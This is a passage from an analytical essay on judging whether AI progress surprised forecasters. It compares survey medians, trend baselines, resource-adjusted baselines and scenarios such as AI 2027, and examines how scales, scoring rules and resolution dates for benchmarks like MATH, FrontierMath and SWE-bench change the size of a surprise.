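The roundness of the answers is more suspicious. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 milestones had a 2016 median of exactly ten years, and 22 had a 2022 median of exactly five or ten. Of the 15 that were ten years away in 2016, three were still ten years away in 2022, and eight had dropped to five, which moved their predicted date only from 2026 to 2027. But people also round off beliefs they do hold, and a distant round number can hold up well. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of those polled at a London lecture series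 in 1972 put human-level AI at least 50 years away.

Other results don't fit the pattern well. The date for all human tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the distance shrank from 45 years to about 37. Most respondents in 2022 were new, so it is hard to say whether anyone changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress* by returning in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016. The combined date for the 49 they could match moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift of 14 years in little more than three, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. In contrast, a new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had, even under a stricter definition. Some respondents probably choose a comfortable distance, but these figures don't show how many.

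When respondents always give the same number of years, their accuracy depends on when they are asked. Suppose a respondent always says "seven years", and the first good history essay came in 2023. Her forecast is six years too early if she is asked in 2010, exactly right in 2016, and six years too late in 2022. Any survey of such respondents taken less than seven years before the event will record an upward surprise, and any taken earlier than that will record a downward one. A count that uses only the latest survey before each breakthrough will therefore tend to find upward surprises, even if respondents know nothing about AI.

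### Predicting what had already happened

In 2019 an AI system called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker. Alexander and two other judges agreed that this met the milestone "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker". AI Impacts kept the question in its 2022 survey so that the surveys would match, and the median answer was 2027. The judges also thought that by 2021 AI could write simple Python sorting code and group unfamiliar images into classes. The 2022 panel expected both in 2025. In his table, Alexander also dates making a video of a scene from a new angle to 2021, while the panel expected it in 2027.

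The question may have misled people. Asking when something will happen implies that it hasn't, so a respondent who knew about Pluribus could reasonably conclude that the survey meant something harder. Alexander checks this explanation against five milestones that, in the judges' view, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. These milestones were still in the future when people answered, yet the median answers ranged from four to ten years, much like the answers for tasks already done. The wording of the question is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

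Machine learning is a large field, and a specialist in robot arms may not follow poker. The judges' rulings are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues judge that the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games was reached in 2020, but Alexander's table still lists it as open in 2023.

A count needs to treat these answers separately. Subtracting the dates for poker gives an upward surprise of eight years, but nothing that happened after the survey contradicted the respondents. They were wrong about what AI could already do, as the forecasters in 2021 may have been wrong about the best MATH score at the time. Including all four cases would add four upward surprises without AI having done anything new.

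### What a group's median can still tell us

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents don't look like accurate forecasters, but reply that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. They leave open how far this applies to their survey. Averaging can reduce error. If independent answers scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of ten years, the average of 250 of them will typically miss by about seven months.

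However, averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. In 2023, 875 respondents answered the question about all human tasks in the fixed-probabilities form, and their combined date was 17 years away. For the 837 who saw fixed years, the combined date was 34 years away. Surveying ten times as many people would have made both estimates more precise without narrowing the gap between them.

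One test of the medians is whether the milestones fell in the order the panel expected. For the 2022 panel, Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. On a measure that compares milestones two at a time, that means ordering 55% to 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. With only 32 milestones, luck could easily produce that correlation. The panel expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but AI still had not done so in mid-2023.

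The test is harsh. In the 2022 survey, half the milestones had the same median date, 2027, so there was no predicted order among them to check, and AI had not yet reached most of the 32 when Alexander did the calculation. A panel could also be poor at ranking tasks five years away and still be able to tell them from tasks fifty years away. But the 2016 panel did badly at that too. It put proving publishable mathematical theorems last, about fifty years away, and OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results ten years after the survey.

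Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar connection within each person's answers. Someone who expects human-level AI early should also expect the steps towards it early. They found no significant correlation between the two forecasts, which suggests that many respondents didn't base their answers on an overall picture of how AI would develop.

The medians are weak evidence of what date researchers originally had in mind, but they are more useful for showing changes of mind. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all human tasks moved 13 years earlier, and 21 of 32 milestones also moved earlier. If respondents had given the same number of years from the present in both surveys, the dates would have moved about a year later. A wording effect that is the same in both years cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other. Chance is a poor explanation for the 13-year shift, which was highly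 significant among respondents who saw fixed probabilities. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The results are therefore decent evidence that progress in those months was faster than researchers had expected.

### Forecasts that someone will score

Respondents had little to gain from thinking hard. In 2023 AI Impacts paid them $50 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. The answers were anonymous, and in 2022 AI Impacts asked only for "current best guesses". Metaculus, by contrast, awards or deducts points when a question closes, and gives more weight to forecasts from people who have done well before.

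The points seem to help. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus did better than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, by 1.25 points over all the questions and 0.88 on those about AI. The advantage may have been smaller on the AI questions simply because they were harder.

Points are a weaker incentive on questions that won't close for decades. On one popular Metaculus question about general AI, the predicted date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, rose again, and dropped steeply in April 2022, when Google described a model that was larger but not very new in design. Some forecasts were also out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, said he had not updated his forecast on the subject for almost two years before revising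 it that spring. A forecast on such a site counts as a current expectation only if the forecaster has reviewed it recently.

A good record doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had months to discuss their answers, and the Olympiad gold medal still surprised them. The result therefore counts against a considered belief rather than a number someone typed halfway through a 16-minute questionnaire.

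## Surprise relative to what: no change, trends, resources and scenarios

The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was almost no surprise relative to the survey's median forecast, but it was a very large surprise relative to an expectation of no change. These are two of the five kinds of baseline in common use.

| Baseline | What it predicts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The score on the day of the forecast | How much did AI improve? |
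| Continued trend | The old rate of improvement, carried forward | Did progress speed up or slow down? |
| Trend adjusted for resources | What the old trend would give for the money and computing power that developers really used | Did developers get more out of the same resources? |
| Crowd's median | The middle forecast of a group | Did this group expect too little or too much? |
| Detailed scenario | One dated path with many particulars | Is the world on this path, and how fast is it moving along it? |

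Hardly anyone expects no change, so a result that beats this baseline shows only that AI improved. A trend baseline comes from a formula, but many people expect roughly what it predicts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat some simple rules of this kind. A crowd's median forecast directly records what people expected. People also write scenarios, but they may think a scenario less likely than not, which makes it awkward to grade.

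### One year and five benchmarks

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed. It asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of the year on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the level of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Epoch AI, and this report adds the differences.

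| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Result minus start | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.53 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +25.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +47 | +20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +48.1 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +38.7 | +0.7 |

Compared with a baseline of no change, all five results are large upward surprises. Compared with the median, Cybench and OSWorld are upward surprises, SWE-bench Verified is a downward one, and the other two results are close to the median. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

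Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These respondents were therefore surprised about as often as their stated uncertainty implied. This was true to some extent even for Cybench, where the median was off by 20 points but most intervals were still wide enough to contain the result.

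A trend would have been a poor baseline for FrontierMath. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% less than four months later. Epoch AI's reviewer made a milder version of this mistake in May 2025, predicting that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thinking that even 75% was not unreasonable. The reviewer later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3. On Cybench, forecasts were too low. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, or thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

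### A starting figure that was already out of date

While people were filling in the survey, o3 also raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. AI Digest updated the reference numbers only several weeks after releasing the survey, so some respondents reasoned from the old figure.

For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast implied a rise of 33 points from the old start, and the actual rise was 78% as large. From the updated start, the median implied a rise of 16.3 points, and the actual rise was 56% as large. The forecast and the result are the same in both calculations, so the surprise relative to the median is 7.1 points either way. But whether progress was "half as fast as expected" or "three-quarters as fast" depends on the starting point.

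On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made after o3 was about 10% above it. The whole group's figure of 40% was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. The two sets of forecasters answered the same question with different information, and neither was as accurate as the combined figure suggests.

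The FrontierMath figures also come from different testers. OpenAI measured o3 at about 24%, while Epoch AI, which also produced the final result, measured it at 18.7%. The rise over the year is therefore 38.7 points from the original starting score, 22 from Epoch AI's score for o3, or 16.7 from OpenAI's. OSWorld is harder still to compare over time, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

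The survey's revenue question shows how an old starting figure can affect a forecast. It gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion, but still far too low. Most of the error therefore came from revenue growing faster than people expected, and only part of it from the old figure.

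### The same year against AI 2027

The survey's respondents expected fast progress, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario that was faster in some respects. It runs from the AI agents of mid-2025 to superhuman AI in 2027, with numbers attached to many of the steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated the pace of progress for each numerical prediction as a percentage of the scenario's pace, and put the overall figure at about 65%. At that speed, a step that the scenario places 12 months after its start takes about 18 months.

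SWE-bench Verified was one of the weaker results. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of that increase, and even at the end of the year it was 80.9%, still below the scenario's summer figure. That year-end score was 26 points above the survey's starting figure but 7 points below the crowd's forecast, and it fell short of the scenario by more.

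OpenAI's revenue, on the other hand, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The coding time horizon was graded against two baselines. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's April 2025 model, among those paths fast enough to match the scenario. But the team had also published a graph with a steeper curve, which contained an error, and growth was 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The result would be a clear downward surprise to someone who had believed the graph in 2025, but almost no surprise to someone who had run the model.

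Apart from the erroneous graph, the original model had "a few outright errors", as the team accepted in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the problems that two critics had found moved one of the model's median dates for a superhuman AI programmer by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any change in what AI could do. To count surprises fairly, one has to measure them against the curve that the observer relied on at the time, errors included, and grade the corrected curve separately.

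METR's time horizon exceeded the forecasts of most of Todd's panel, but it roughly matched one *AI 2027* curve and fell behind the other.

### How to average a scenario

The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that subject to dominate, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have raised this to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice seems sensible if the aim is to track capability.

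By July 2026, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. This is defensible, since a current estimate of pace should use current data. But the new estimate covers a different set of predictions, so not all of the increase can count as evidence that progress sped up.

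A starting figure also caused trouble for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research. After publishing the scenario, the team lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. Reality then looked far behind schedule on this metric, partly because the scenario had started too high. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that "pace" is a less natural description in this case.

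*Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from autumn 2025, was much more favorable. It judged that the world was only about a month behind, since nearly everything due by August in the scenario had happened by the end of September. But the scenario came out in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken about six, a pace of 83%. At that pace, the delay would grow to nearly five months over two years of the scenario. Readers could easily miss this growth because "one month behind" sounds like a fixed delay.

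### Is a scenario an expectation?

The scenario can get a low grade even if events match what its authors expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but that their medians were somewhat later. If those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, it was more likely than not that the real date would be later than the scenario's.

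The specific details are even less likely to all be right. Twenty independent details that each have a 90% chance of being right will all be right only 12% of the time. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host suggested that the authors meant the date, the general course of development and the number of strange events to be reasonable, while many specific details were unlikely. Lifland called this "pretty right". This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the scenario harder to prove wrong. Numbers such as the SWE-bench score provide the best test of the scenario.

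Although the 65% grade meant that progress was slower than in the scenario, AI coding was still advancing faster than the forecasters had recently expected. In April 2026, less than two months after that grade, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

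By November, one measure was also ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The scenario reached that speed-up five months later. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given a speed-up that large a probability below 4%, so its surprisal was at least 4.6 bits. METR's estimate is uncertain, and it concerns the speed of research at one company. The five-month lead does not replace the estimate that AI is running at 75% of the scenario's pace, because the two figures measure different things.

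### AlphaGo and the size of the computer

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. Many people were astonished. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the earlier program Crazy Stone, had thought such a victory was about ten years away. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) cites the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who argued that AlphaGo was less surprising once one allowed for the effort involved and for improvements in hardware and data.

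Brundage's argument starts with AlphaGo's hardware. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. When DeepMind varied the hardware, the program's rating ranged from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of online games, and it had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore compares the best play from a huge project with the best play from a small one. Brundage wanted to see the older programs run on a comparable cluster, which would show how much of the gap came from better methods.

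That would be a resource-adjusted baseline, a forecast of how good Go programs would be with this much computing power, data and staff, rather than how good they would be in 2016. Brundage still considered AlphaGo impressive, but thought the adjustment should make people at least slightly less surprised.

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. On that dating, the breakthrough came two years later than Yamashita's trend predicted, although it came much earlier than Coulom expected. Progress slowed in the years after 2011, so a trend drawn in 2015 would probably have given a later date. A trend baseline therefore depends on the years chosen for its start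 and end.

### Correcting for money and computing power

Trends in AI performance usually depend on trends in resources. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the computing power used to train leading systems grew 300,000-fold between the two programs in its title, an image classifier from 2012 and a successor to AlphaGo from 2017. Anyone who extends the performance trend of those years for another five assumes another 300,000-fold increase or something else to replace it. If spending slows and performance growth slows with it, that is a downward surprise relative to the original trend but possibly not relative to one adjusted for resources.

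The adjustment needs care because better methods achieve more with the same computing power. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares accounting for this to correcting old prices for inflation. AlphaZero, for example, needed an eighth of the computing power to match what AlphaGo Zero had achieved a year earlier. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

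One objection to subtracting the effect of extra resources is that people may not have foreseen the resources either. Someone who predicted in 2014 that Go would take another decade was partly predicting that nobody would spend so much on it. According to one account of a meeting of game-AI experts about a year before AlphaGo's victory, most agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress, but they apparently didn't know that one was coming.

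A forecaster can deal with this by making two predictions, one about resources and one about results for a given level of resources. Suppose that scores have risen 5 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and she expects one more tenfold increase. The developer instead uses a hundred times as much, and the score rises 12 points. Of her 7-point surprise, 5 points come from the extra computing power and 2 from results better than the old trend implied for that much computing power. Someone studying whether AI methods are improving faster should look at the 2 points, while a government that was unprepared for the new system should look at all 7.

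Without separate predictions, it is easy to blame the wrong part of a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later wrote *Language models surprised us*, published a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. According to Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 30% a year and Alexander puts at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. The surprise was how much developers could do with the giant data centres, which were themselves foreseeable.

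Alexander attributes that error to the choice of task. Cotra's figure came mainly from an image-recognition problem on which researchers had already found the easy improvements, while frontier work had much more room to improve. A resource adjustment based on the wrong task can be off by a factor of ten.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The same question came up with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, ten years after AlphaGo. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on an index that combines many tests. That was 23 points more than Google's previous model of the same class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 12 more than the newer but smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score. A customer who used only Google's larger models would see a large jump, while someone following the whole industry would see Google catching up.

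In October 2026 Google acknowledged that Argon had scored above the earlier trend, but attributed this to more computing power and more investment in its organisation, as Decrypt reported that month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". If Google's explanation is right, Argon is an upward surprise relative to the old trend but may not be one after adjusting for resources. Testing this explanation would require figures for the extra computing power and for the gains from similar increases in earlier models. Google's position became less clear in November, when The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called AI helping to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, though he may have been referring partly to models that came after Argon.

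Resources matter when a model runs as well as when it is trained. Argon matches GPT-6 Astra's score, but Artificial Analysis found that it produced an average of 62,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, more than twice Astra's 27,000. At the discounted launch price, Argon cost $1.99 per task, about 40% less than Astra's $3.26. At the standard price, it would cost $3.98, about 22% more than Astra.

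### Points, doublings and odds

Two people can use the same baseline and still disagree about the size of a surprise if one measures it in percentage points and the other in doublings. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% when measured in doublings, but only a fifth as large in percentage points.

Odds are a better measure than doublings for high scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. The median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified meant 7.3 solved problems for each failure, and the result was 4.2, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. On OSWorld, the forecast was 1.5 successes per failure and the result was 2.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of almost 1.8. The OSWorld surprise is nearly twice as large as the SWE-bench Verified one in percentage points, but about the same size in odds.

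Changing the scale can turn a score from above trend to below trend, although it cannot turn a score above someone's stated forecast into one below it. Suppose a score was 10% two years ago and 20% last year. Adding the same number of points again predicts 30% this year, doubling again predicts 40%, and increasing the odds by the same factor again predicts 36%. A result of 35% is then an upward surprise by the first method, a downward surprise by the second, and almost no surprise by the third. A claim that AI is "above trend" is therefore incomplete without the scale on which the trend was straight.

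The Elo ratings used in Go and chess are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. *Performance Trends in AI* points out that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating. This linear growth understates the improvement, because the 800 points or so between AlphaGo's weakest and strongest hardware correspond to odds of about 100 to 1.

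### When steady progress looks sudden

Some metrics make gradual improvement almost invisible at first. A long task may earn no credit unless the system gets every step right. If a task has 30 steps and the system succeeds at each with 90% probability, it finishes the whole task 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 74% of the time.

The table shows a hypothetical system whose chance of failing a step halves with each new version. The table assumes that steps fail independently and that the system cannot correct its mistakes.

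| Chance of failing a step | 30-step tasks completed | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 10% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 47% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 69% | 55 steps |

Someone watching only the 30-step task would see two versions that hardly ever succeed, then a steep rise. A straight line through the first two rows predicts 8% for the third version, but the result is 21%. The length in the last column roughly doubles each time, so someone watching that column would find nothing unusual. METR's time horizon resembles the last column, which helps explain why it can rise steadily while individual benchmarks stay near zero and then quickly approach their maximum scores.

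Researchers have argued about this under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small language models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if it could not be predicted by extending the results of smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring method often created the jump. When partly correct answers received credit, performance on the same tasks improved smoothly with model size.

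Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even with metrics that gave partial credit. A forecaster who knew only the early scores could be surprised on those tasks whichever metric she used. A sudden rise in completed tasks is also a real change for users who need the whole task done, even if performance on the individual steps improved gradually.

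The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of scale. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easy-to-verify software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The longest of these horizons is 40 to 60 times the shortest, or between five and six doublings. Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026 that METR's horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, the same AI system would look nearly two years more advanced on the easy-to-verify tasks than on the companies' ordinary work.

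## What counts as achieved, and on what date

Nobody can score a forecast until someone has decided what happened. Forecasters call this decision the question's resolution, and the rules for making it the resolution criteria. Good criteria specify how well the AI system must perform, which tools and how much money or computing time it may use, and who decides doubtful cases. They also specify which date counts. A company might finish a model in March, a tester might first see it do the task in May, and a paper on the result might appear in July. The model then meets a 30 June deadline unless the criteria use the paper's date.

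### One paper and one deadline

Forecasters underestimated the best score on the MATH benchmark by more than 37 points, but they would have overestimated it if the cutoff had been two days earlier. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced the benchmark and its 12,500 problems, had noted that accuracy was "increasing very slowly".

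The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%, up from 6.9% the year before (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, 2022). The result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Ajeya Cotra dates the paper to 29 June, one day before the deadline, while Steinhardt says the result came out on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt was probably using the date of Google's announcement, Dyer and Gur-Ari's *Minerva* (2022), which appeared on 30 June. The contest's rules, quoted in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, accepted a score from a published paper or a laboratory's official channels, even if outsiders couldn't use the model, so Minerva's result counted on either date.

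If the deadline had been two days earlier, on 28 June, the best published score would still have been 6.9%. Forecasters in September 2021 would not have changed their predictions for such a small difference, so the 12.7% forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

The contest's later deadlines would soon have corrected that impression. The same forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. The 2023 result was 69.6%, almost 49 points above their forecast. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). If the contest's only deadline had been 28 June 2022, it would have recorded only the downward surprise.

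The exact deadline mattered much less for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams. The forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%. DeepMind's Gopher model had already scored 60.0% on 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, and in March 2022 its Chinchilla model reached 67.5%, which was the result at the June deadline. With any deadline from 8 December onwards, the score would have beaten the forecast.

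Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, but the MMLU miss may be partly due to the forecasting website, Hypermind, which limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his own interval would have contained the MMLU result without that limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. On the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, the forecasts were 2.3 points too low and 3.8 points too high.

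### The same test under other rules

Forecasters in 2021 probably didn't overlook an existing result, although Cotra's footnote about an unpublished MATH result of about 20% raised that possibility. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the Minerva paper, gives the figure as 19.1%. Minerva's developers obtained it themselves by testing davinci-002, a publicly available OpenAI model. Another research team was still calling davinci-002 the latest version of GPT-3 in June 2022, so the model almost certainly came out after the contest had closed.

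The 19.1% does matter for the imagined deadline of 28 June. A model that could beat the forecast was already available by then, but nobody had published its score. The apparent downward surprise would have arisen only because the score was unpublished.

The number of attempts also made a large difference. Minerva solved 33.6% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, and 50.3% when its developers had it write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. The contest's rules set no limit on attempts, so the higher figure counted.

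The table shows how far the result would have been from the forecast under different rules. The third row uses a different team's result, from a small sample of the problems.

| What counts | Deadline | Score | Difference from the 12.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores on the full test, without tools | 28 June | 6.9% | −5.8 points |
| Anything a public model could do without tools | 28 June | 19.1% | +6.4 points |
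| Answers found by running a computer program | 28 June | 72.2% | +59.5 points |
| The contest's rules, but one answer per problem | 30 June | 33.6% | +20.9 points |
| The contest's rules as they stood | 30 June | 50.3% | +37.6 points |

Only the first row gives a downward surprise. The direction of the MATH surprise is therefore fairly secure, but its size isn't.

The rules had a subtler effect in the contest's second year. Steinhardt had by then registered his own forecast for June 2023, with a median of 73%, and the official result was slightly lower, at 69.6%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* explains that the paper that reported this result also contained a better way of choosing among several answers, which added about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded this method because its developers had trained it on data that the rules didn't allow. Had he accepted it, the score would have been close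 to 80%, and he would have been slightly surprised by how high it was instead of how low.

Readers of that post also argued about whether tools were allowed. One pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% soon after the deadline using Code Interpreter, which lets the model run programs, and that nothing in the question's text ruled this out. Someone who had helped to collect human scores on the benchmark replied that its designers had assumed no calculator. On many of the contest problems, a short program can try a thousand possible answers and pick the one that works, which tests a different skill. That is a good reason for the restriction, but it belonged in the question's text. The person who replied instead cited a comment posted on another site in early 2022, months after the first forecasts.

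### Abilities found late

A model can have an ability for months before anyone discovers how to bring it out. The 72.2% in the table comes from such a case. OpenAI announced Codex, a language model for writing software, in the summer of 2021. That December, *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) first reported that Codex could also do advanced mathematics if asked in the right way.

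The researchers found a way to use an existing model, Codex, instead of training a new one for mathematics. They put the words "write a program" before each problem and ran the program Codex produced. In the June 2022 version of the paper, this gave correct answers to 72.2% of 90 problems drawn from six MATH topics. The GPT-3 model davinci-002, working in words alone, solved 25.5%.

Their headline figure was even higher, at 81.1%, but it is harder to accept as a test score. When a program gave a wrong answer, the team showed Codex a similar solved problem and let it try again, up to five times, stopping once the answer was right. Allowing repeated guesses until one is correct can raise the score. The 72.2% figure doesn't have this problem, but with only 90 questions, its margin of error is about nine points either way. The June figures also come from a newer version of Codex, so they don't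 show how well the 2021 version would have done.

Dating the ability from the model's release instead of the paper makes it months older. The release date is closer to what people usually mean by "what AI could do", but nobody can know at release that the model has the ability, and the date changes whenever someone finds the ability in an older model. Such discoveries can only move an achievement earlier, so a ruling that AI had not done something by a deadline is always a little provisional, and more so if few people tried. The delay before discovery is probably short for a popular benchmark with prizes and prestige attached, but it could be long for a task that nobody is paid to test.

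Even a model's release date can come after its score was first known. One entrant in the 2022 forecasting tournament and in Steinhardt's contest skipped the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's score "many months before the public".

Dating errors also affect forecasts that extend a trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra revisits her January prediction that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. She had started from about five hours at the beginning of January, but the model with that score, Claude Opus 4.5, had come out on 24 November. If the horizon doubles every 118 days, as it had since 2024, her starting date gives about 43 hours by the end of 2026, and the release date gives about 53.

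A measurement can also change after it is published. On 20 February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it corrected an error in its calculation, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. A question on whether any model would reach 14 hours by the end of February would have resolved as yes under the original estimate and no under the corrected one, unless its criteria covered corrections.

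### Ten forecasts scored in August

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also made ten predictions about practical tasks, which don't produce a score as benchmarks do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. On 13 August she published a review of how the predictions stood (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

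| Task | Chance given in January | Cotra's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a kind of story game | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Play Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, like a top player | 20% | Not done |
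| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not done |
| Make a long game as good as certain favourites | 20% | Not done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal | 20% | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

The olympiad is the easiest to judge. Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 in July, so they must have solved every problem, including the hardest.

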